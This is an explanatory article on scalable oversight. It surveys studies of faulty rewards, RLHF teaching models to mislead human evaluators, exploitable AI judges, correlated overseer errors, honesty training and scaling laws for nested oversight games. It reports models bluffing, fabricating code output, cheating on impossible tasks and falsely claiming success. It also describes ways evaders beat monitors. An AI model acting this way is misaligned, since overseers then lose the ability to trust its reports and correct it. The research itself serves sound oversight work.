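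Real training stops after a limited time, so noise can still lower the final result. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that the Python model scored about 15 or 16 when J was 0.3 and 20.8 with clean rewards. They also describe an experiment in which a larger Qwen model reached 72% on a set of maths problems when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were flipped, compared with about 76% when none were. A Llama model collapsed in the same experiment with only 30% flipped, which the formula doesn't predict.

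The result is very different if the overseer always approves a certain kind of wrong answer. Suppose training could produce either of two models. One solves 60% of its tasks and admits failure on the rest, so it scores 0.60. The other solves the same 60% and gives convincing wrong answers to the rest. If the overseer approves all of those answers, the second model scores 1.00. Training will favour it, although it is no better at the tasks and hides its failures. An otherwise accurate overseer who flipped 1% of verdicts at random would give both models an average of 0.598, so bluffing would gain nothing.

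A low error rate at the start does not rule this out. Suppose that before training the system also fails 40% of its tasks, but only one failure in 40 is convincing. The overseer is then wrong about 1% of all tasks, and an audit would rate it 99% reliable. By the end of training, every failure is convincing and the same overseer is wrong about 40% of tasks. Christiano's figure of 0.01 applies when the overseer has a 1% chance of error on each action. Here the 1% is an average over many answers the overseer judges correctly and a few it always gets wrong, and the reward for those few shifts by a full point.

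If developers train the next system on approved answers, the damage carries over. From 100 tasks, the honest model supplies 60 examples, all correct. The bluffing model supplies 100, of which 40 are wrong, and the overseer can't tell which. If the bluffing model then answers the sub-questions in the ten-part chain, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The honest model would leave about four of the ten sub-questions unanswered, but the overseer would know which ones and could stop or look for help elsewhere.

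A study by Khalifa and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi discuss suggests that models can inherit cheating this way. The researchers trained six models on worked solutions from another model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Without the cheating examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance only levelled off. These numbers are too small to show that inheritance makes cheating more common, though inheritance seems to have made the consequences worse. Removing examples that earned a reward without succeeding prevented the inherited cheating, but developers need ground truth to identify those examples.

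### What training experiments have found

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a system can raise its score from an imperfect judge before its work gets worse. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores, either through reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of *n* attempts. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which counted as the true one, rose and then fell.

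When they chose the best of *n* attempts, the true score followed the formula

R = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β. At twice that distance, the answers are no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues had chosen this formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models held up better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a similarly regular pattern with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth, and their formula also accounts for how much data the reward model learned from.

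Random error alone would not have made the true score fall. If each score were the true one plus independent noise, under mild assumptions a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. With noise as variable as the true quality, half of any gain in score would be a gain in true quality. Gao and colleagues thought the fall came mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the model would keep rewarding extra length after it had stopped helping. All the labels in this experiment were correct, so the reward models' mistakes began as learning errors and became supervision errors when the models started judging answers.

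Training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

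| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | A model of careful human verdicts on such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | A model of chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise was not due to carelessness. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first one. The trained models also wrote code that was harder to read and invented more persuasive evidence for wrong answers.

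Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed rewards probably caused the misleading behavior. This is the most direct evidence for the selection effect that Bowkis and colleagues describe, although the evaluators were short of time and the models were small even by 2024 standards. In earlier work, a detector had identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

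Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to the program that checked the answers. Random faults delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Systematically rejecting correct answers usually had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

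Systematic approval of wrong answers did lasting damage. In one test, the checker approved any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving because nearly every answer earned the full reward. When the trigger word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a sound checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The word itself mattered less than the behaviour that came with it, and training collapsed when the trigger was common at the start and usually appeared in worse answers.

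In another test, the checker approved answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one. The researchers then halved the range by allowing errors on one side only. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained a worse model, apparently because it pushed every answer in the same direction. Developers who chose the checker with the lower initial error rate would have ended up with the worse model.

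A collapse this complete would be hard to miss. Real AI judges have caused similar collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve answers that began that way. Anyone who read a few outputs would have stopped the training.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) produced a failure that is harder to detect. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered school-level maths problems, judged its own answers and trained on the results. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers became shorter and tidier but still contained arithmetic mistakes. Other judges, including larger models and models from other developers, also accepted many of them. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead,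 the gap between approval and accuracy did not grow.

The gap was so large partly because Zhou had made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The judge's approval rate can exceed the system's accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*. When the model could reason at length and got 84% of problems right, the gap was only 9 percentage points. By the same limit, the model in the earlier example that solves 60% of its tasks can gain at most 0.40 by bluffing. A chain of overseers would be most exposed to undetected errors soon after moving to harder work, when the newest system still failed often.

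Not every wrong approval leads to further errors. Gupta and Joshi discuss one set of faulty programming tests that inflated a model's rewards without affecting its accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong approvals did not grow over 800 training steps. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that models usually memorise an approved wrong answer for that one question. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Judges approved their own students' wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

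A judge's treatment of a whole kind of question or style of answer did spread to new questions. Judges that favoured long answers made models write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this.

Impossible tasks show how often models bluff, because any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task in 29% of samples. The figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also don't show how often a reviewer would have believed a model if nobody had known the task was impossible.

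### Whether better judges and honesty training help

Zhou's experiments also provide the strongest evidence that a better procedure can remove these errors. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when instructed to redo the calculation, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. When this independent judge was used as the training reward, it approved no wrong answers and the gap never appeared.

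The method works because a judge that has reached its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. Its rate of wrong approvals therefore can't exceed its own failure rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. In supervision by rounds, the judge is usually weaker than the system it judges, and a judge that can't solve a problem on its own gains little from trying it first.

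Judges that reason before giving a verdict may also be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with such judges improved according to a much larger model that served as the gold standard. Models trained with judges that didn't reason got high scores from those judges but did badly by the gold standard. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, the reasoning judges didn't prevent exploitation, because the models' outputs had fooled the gold standard too. A better score from a stronger AI judge is therefore weak evidence of real improvement unless something else confirms it.

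A larger judge can also miss simple mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter judge that approved a much smaller model's fluent answer, which gave 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28. The small model's accuracy did not improve under this judge, but rose by about 5 percentage points when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead.

Developers can also repair a judge once they know its weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that models had learned to fool with empty answers and meaningless symbols. Retraining the judge on those tricks cut the average number of wrong approvals during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found tricks that worked between 9% and 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable approvals during reinforcement learning, and each covered one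 task or a few models.

Judges can lose accuracy just because the systems they judge get better. In another study from the survey, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. A judge that passes its tests in one round may therefore need new tests in the next. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker for one training step in ten undid most of the damage when learning had only stalled. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it for every second step, and even then the models usually kept the habit that triggered the wrong approvals.

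Honesty training instead rewards a model for admitting failure. Let *q* be the chance that the overseer approves a wrong answer presented as right, and *h* the reward for admitting failure. Admitting failure earns more reward than bluffing whenever *h* is greater than *q*. In the example of the two models, *q* is 1. Raising *h* from 0 to 0.5 lifts the honest model's score from 0.60 to 0.80, but the bluffing model still scores 1.00. If *h* were 1, a model could earn full marks without attempting anything.

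Punishing bluffs has the same limit. Suppose an admission earns nothing, a successful bluff earns 1, and an exposed bluff loses *c*. Bluffing then has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of success, *q*, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 9 deters bluffs that succeed less than 90% of the time, but no penalty deters a bluff that always succeeds. Honesty rewards should therefore work well against mistakes that the overseer sometimes catches, but poorly against those that are never caught.

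The results from Yue and Vance fit this pattern. In their experiments, "I don't know" earned half the reward for a correct answer. A Llama model trained with an answer key gave 11 wrong answers per 100 new questions. When it was trained with a lenient judge instead, it hardly learned to say "I don't know" and gave 18 wrong answers per 100. They also tried a method that needed no judge or answer key. It rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its own samples agreed on, and for declining to answer when they disagreed. This worked about as well as the answer key on new questions, but like any vote among copies, it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

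Stricter judges made the model more cautious but introduced a new systematic error. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. On questions it had never trained on, the Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), on when training teaches models to bluff, describes a similar overcorrection in which models trained under some rewards called correct programs faulty.

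Twelve verdicts changed the model's behaviour on more than a hundred questions it had not seen, which suggests that honesty might also spread from a few well-chosen examples. Developers could reward honesty on tasks they can check and hope that it carries over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues consider this and scalable oversight the two main ways to deal with undetected errors. But they object that nobody can measure whether honesty has carried over to a task if nobody can tell when the answers are wrong.

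## Whether different overseers make the same mistakes

If three copies of a system each fail 1% of the time, a vote among them may remove nearly every mistake or none, depending on whether they fail on the same questions. A shared failure is a case that several overseers get wrong together. People who favour voting and debate expect shared failures to be rare enough to tolerate, while people who worry most about undetected errors expect shared failures to make up much of the error that remains after checking. Anyone with an answer key can test this part of the disagreement by counting how often several overseers fail together.

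### How many shared failures a vote can survive

In the ten-part chain with votes of three, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.3% in the first round and soon almost vanishes, as long as the copies fail independently. Let *c* be the share of sub-questions that all three copies get wrong together. The vote on a sub-answer then fails in two ways. The question may be a shared failure, which has probability *c*, or at least two copies may slip independently, which has probability of about 3e². Each answer rests on ten such votes, so the chance that at least one of them fails is about ten times as large:

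e(next) ≈ 10(c + 3e²).

This is an approximation for small rates, because it adds up the chances of failures that can occasionally coincide.

The error rate settles where e(next) equals *e*, which means that 30e² − e + 10c = 0. The smaller solution is

e = (1 − √(1 − 1200c))/60.

If *c* is 0.05%, or one sub-question in 2,000, the square root is about 0.63 and the error rate settles near 0.6%. If *c* is 0.1%, the number under the square root is negative, so the equation has no real solution and the error rate keeps growing until the approximation breaks down. The threshold is *c* = 1/1200, or about 0.083%.

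| Rounds | No shared failures | *c* = 0.05% | *c* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.80% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.69% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 0.64% | 1.7% |
| 5 | below 0.0001% | 0.62% | 2.0% |

Larger panels lower the error rate, but no number of copies can bring it below 10*c*. With five copies, the term for independent slips shrinks from 3e² to about 10e³, and the chain with *c* at 0.1% settles at about 1%.

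Keeping *c* the same in every round is also optimistic. If all the copies in the next round learn the same wrong labels, the mistakes they inherit become shared failures too. In that case, *c* grows about tenfold each round, from 0.05% to 0.5% to 5%, and voting doesn't slow this growth. The constant *c* in the table fits a chain in which training removes most inherited mistakes or leaves different copies with different ones.

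### Why overlap harms a vote but helps a chain

For two overseers with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra overlap. Whatever the correlation, both cannot be wrong more often than the better of the two is. The chance that at least one is wrong is p₁ + p₂ minus the chance that both are, so any overlap that raises one figure lowers the other by the same amount.

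| Errors of 10% and 5% | Both wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 0% | 15% |
| Independent | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Coincide as often as possible | 5% | 10% |

The middle column applies when one overseer checks the other, since the check fails only if both miss the mistake. The last column applies when an answer needs both overseers to be right. Overlap helps in that case because the same number of mistakes affects fewer answers. For the same reason, the first-round error rate of the ten-part chain without voting can be anywhere from 1%, the rate of a single part, to 10%, the sum of all ten.

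The chain with voting is less reliable when the three copies answering one sub-question make the same mistakes, but more reliable when mistakes on the ten different sub-questions tend to occur together. Whether "correlated" errors are harmful or helpful therefore depends on which errors are being compared.

### How much language models' mistakes overlap

When two overseers make different mistakes, their disagreement can alert people to a problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a harder set of 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the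 same company were more likely to share wrong answers, as were pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used single models in place of the answer key to judge other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. Supervision in rounds usually puts a weaker judge over a stronger system, so underrating may matter at least as much as overrating.

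*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures overlap in models' mistakes with a score that discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

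In the same paper's 12 pairings of a weak supervisor with a stronger student, the student gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Differences in accuracy explained much of this pattern, but not all of it. If models make more similar mistakes as they improve, voting should become less effective, and so should weak-to-strong training, which relies on the hope that a stronger student will correct its supervisor.

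The shared failure rate *c* is harder to find than a correlation between pairs, because pairwise correlations don't determine it. Suppose three overseers each err on half of all questions, and any two of them err together on a quarter, as they would if their errors were independent. If the third is right on every question the other two both get wrong, the three never all fail together. If the third is wrong on all of those questions, they all fail together a quarter of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and counts joint failures directly.

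| Task | Models | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| Graduate-level science, written answers | Not all of the above | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

In mathematics, a model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.3%. In science, joint failure almost disappears because the questions offer several options and some model usually picks the right one, perhaps by guessing. Overseers who write reports on servers or assess research don't have a list of options to choose from.

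These rates are far above 0.083%, but the questions were also far harder than ones a system gets right 99% of the time, so it is fairer to compare the share of mistakes that all the systems make. The ten-part chain starts with 1% of answers wrong and can tolerate about a twelfth of those mistakes being shared. In Chen's mathematics test, the best model failed on 16.4% of problems and all 67 models failed on 5.2%, so every other model also failed on nearly a third of the problems the best model missed. Any three of the models would all fail on at least that 5.2%. The counts are small, and the models may give different wrong answers to the same problem, which would alert anyone comparing them. Still, if the proportion were similar on easier questions and the wrong answers matched, three votes would not be enough.

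Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses overlap as the number of independent votes a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, that number is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion.

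All of these studies used fixed questions. A system trained to earn a panel's approval will move toward outputs that the whole panel overrates, and the panel members' mistakes may overlap much more on those outputs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring this overlap on outputs that the trained system can reach.

### Whether different model families help

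Choosing overseers from different developers reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, training a simple classifier for each model to read its verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, in the formula for two overseers, correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest depends on how accurate each overseer is. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so developers would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

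Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges all combined models from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family made the panel slightly less independent, apparently because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Using a different kind of automated judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were also correlated.

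Using different models can help. Chen compared votes among different models of similar accuracy with votes among repeated answers from the best one. The different models had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers, and their votes were about 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. This matters for reliability amplification, which relies on copies of one system. But when the models differed in accuracy, the weaker ones often outvoted the strongest, and the average panel of three did worse than its best member.

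Developers can also find some shared failures without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to two overseers separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". An overseer who accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both overseers accept both claims in the same 6 pairs out of 100, they share at least 6 errors. The method misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts can never rule such cases out. Finding no shared errors this way is therefore only weak evidence that there are none, especially if the overseers were trained to be consistent.

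### People as a second opinion

People's mistakes seem to overlap less with an AI model's than another model's mistakes do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. The majority answer from three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

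Nobody has a dependable way of knowing which source to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of confidence measures and pairings, and even the best rule for each did slightly worse on average than using the better of the two sources alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had found less potential benefit from combining people and AI. People corrected GPT-5-mini on only 8.9% of the questions, and using both raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to show when to ask a person.

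The advantage also shrinks when people work with AI help, which is what most plans for scalable oversight propose. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet correctly answered 20.6%. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because people with help did better on the questions Sonnet got right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the loss of nearly half the useful corrections. The groups were not a controlled comparison, so the help may not account for all of the difference, but a similar drop appeared when Gemini divided the work into subtasks.

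Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may explain part of this. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy was 75%. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

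Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, so neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. The participants were not experts and the help was simple, so the result is weak evidence about full debates.

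Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who talked to the assistant for longer were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That works while people know things the model doesn't. Once they defer on nearly everything, they repeat the model's mistakes, and the two together provide little more than one independent judgment.

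Giving overseers different information is a more promising way to keep them from making the same mistakes. If they all read only a server's log, they may all miss a line that an intruder has disguised, but an overseer who looks at network traffic instead might notice the intruder. With human reviewers, it may help to withhold the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its conclusion. They also suggest asking people for a judgement before showing them any advice. Zhou's AI judge similarly became far stricter once it had to commit to its own answer first. In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both possible answers before letting them question the model. These people were right more often when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy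 did not clearly improve.

Second opinions in medicine have the same problem. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure how far an AI tool's errors overlap with its clinicians' errors before using the tool, and then work to keep the two sets of errors independent. A similar audit of AI overseers would need cases with known answers, and the overlap in their errors might change with every new system.

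### Ten studies that share one theory

Shared assumptions also mislead people who add up evidence, even if each piece is sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has written ten papers, each giving a reason to think the agent's successor isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten arguments may fail.

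Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that before reading the papers, the team thinks the successor is as likely to be scheming as not. If the theory is right, each study certainly gives a reassuring result for a safe agent and does so half the time for a scheming one. Ten reassuring results from a scheming agent would then be a 1-in-1,024 coincidence, and the team would put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that in this case the studies reassure whatever the agent is like. The probability of ten reassuring results from a scheming agent is then

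0.9 × (1/1024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the agent is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. A hundred more papers of the same kind would leave it at 9%. The chance that the theory is wrong limits the evidence just as *c* limits a vote.

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such overlap: AI agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions. They note that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear related. Chen found the same difficulty with pairs of models. The overlap can also change suddenly, because if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once. They doubt that existing forms of debate or recursive reward modeling can handle this, because those methods include no way to combine uncertain findings that depend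 on one another.

One remedy they mention is to map the dependence in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records which uncertainties affect which others and how strongly. In the example, the diagram would show the theory once, with arrows to all ten studies, and the calculated chance of scheming would be 9% instead of 0.1%. But somebody has to know about the shared assumption and estimate how likely it is to be wrong. If that estimate were 1% instead of 10%, the same ten studies would leave about a 1% chance of scheming, so the result depends almost entirely on a number that can't be obtained from the studies.

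Relying on a few key papers would make the map simpler, but the team would have to trust whoever chose them. The map may be more useful for showing where new evidence would matter most. One more study that was just as informative but didn't rest on the theory would lower the estimated chance of scheming from 9% to about 5%, which is further than any number of extra studies that rest on the theory could lower it.

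## How many rounds to use and how far each should reach

Developers who supervise in rounds have to decide how much more capable each new system should be than its overseer. Smaller steps make each judgement more likely to be right, because the two are closer in ability, but they also require more rounds, and each round is another chance to approve a faulty system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call supervision in rounds "nested scalable oversight". In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they expressed this trade-off as a formula and used games between language models to estimate the numbers in it.

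### The chance of getting through every round

Engels and colleagues treat a round as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, the evader, that tries to get past it. They rate both on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rank players. If the overseer's rating is G and the evader's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10ᵈ), where d = (H − G)/400.

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

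Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's comparisons of chatbot replies. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, a model plays as badly as possible. Above it, skill rises in a straight line, with a slope equal to the points of skill gained per point of general ability. Eventually skill levels off because nobody can play better, as in noughts and crosses. They tested this on a counting game in which players add between one and four to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. The models' ratings showed all three stages, though some weaker models didn't fit the curve well.

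A chain of rounds succeeds only if the overseer wins every one, so the formula multiplies the chances together. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Suppose also that it is exactly as good at evading as that overseer is at overseeing, so the gap in game skill is zero. An evader with the same general ability as the overseer would then be 400 points worse at the game. With *n* equal steps, the overseer's lead in each round is 400 − 400/*n* points, and the chance of winning them all is

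1/(1 + 10ˣ)ⁿ, where x = 1/n − 1.

| Rounds | General gap in each round | Chance of winning one round | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 points | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 points | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 points | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Two rounds are best here. More rounds would make each step smaller, but smaller steps help less and less, because the overseer loses one game in eleven even to an evader of equal general ability.

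Steps can also be too small. When the overseer has a very large lead, its chance of losing a round is roughly proportional to 10 raised to the power *s*/400, where *s* is the size of the step, and the number of rounds is proportional to 1/*s*. The total risk is therefore lowest when *s* is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, which takes about nine rounds to cover a general gap of 1,500 points. With a smaller lead, the best step is larger, like the 200 points in the example.

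### When a single round is best

Extra rounds do harm if the evader is at least as good as the overseer when their general abilities are equal. Suppose the gap in game skill is 400 points, the same as the gap in general ability. One round then succeeds 9.1% of the time, two rounds 5.8% and three 3.2%. Even with small steps, the overseer never has a better than even chance in any round, so each round at least halves the chance that all the rounds up to that point have succeeded. Engels and colleagues proved that one round is best when the sides are evenly matched at equal ability, and found the same by calculation when the evader had the advantage.

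One round is also best if greater general ability no longer makes overseers better at overseeing, because a more capable overseer in the middle of the chain would then bring no benefit.

The overseer's lead at equal ability matters most. If the gap in game skill stays at zero but the general gap grows to 800 points, that lead doubles to 800 points, and five rounds succeed 88% of the time. The more capable target is easier to reach only because the evader's skill at the game has stayed the same while its general ability has grown. If the lead instead stays at 400 points, the best chance of success falls to 33% for a general gap of 800 points and 19% for one of 1,200. Dividing the distance into rounds slows the decline but doesn't stop it. To hold success steady over longer distances, the overseer's skill has to grow faster than the evader's.

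High reliability requires a large lead. For a 99% chance of success over two rounds covering 400 points in total, the overseer needs a lead of about 1,120 points, enough to beat an equally capable evader about 998 times in 1,000.

### Estimates from four games

Engels and colleagues had up to 14 models play both sides of four games. They fitted lines to the ratings and used those lines to estimate the best chance of success for a final system rated 400 points above the first overseer.

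| Game | Side whose skill rises faster with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden opponent | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Auditing code for a hidden backdoor | Evader | 10.0% |
| A wargame set at a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than guessing once, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so comparing the raw figures makes debate look far better than it is.

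An overseer that improves faster than the evader can still fail if it starts too far behind. In the wargame, evaders' skill barely changed with general ability, so the low estimate must mean that the first overseer would lose about nine games in ten even in a single round. In the code-auditing game, overseers started ahead but evaders gained more from general ability, so two rounds were best only for a middle range of gaps and a single round was best for large ones. In the other three games, the best number of rounds rose with the gap. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer both starts ahead and improves faster.

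In a blog post also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team reports that success falls quickly to zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points. In the paper, debate is an exception, and its estimated success levels off near 50%. For comparison, the team cites an American safety standard of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours.

These estimates are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than as forecasts. The researchers measured single rounds only, so no system that had passed one round went on to oversee another. They also prompted the models to play their parts, and a model told to evade an overseer may behave differently from one that training has made deceptive. The general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so even the 400-point estimates rely on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers also assumed that skill never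 levelled off. Many systems in use by late 2026 are far more capable than any they tested.

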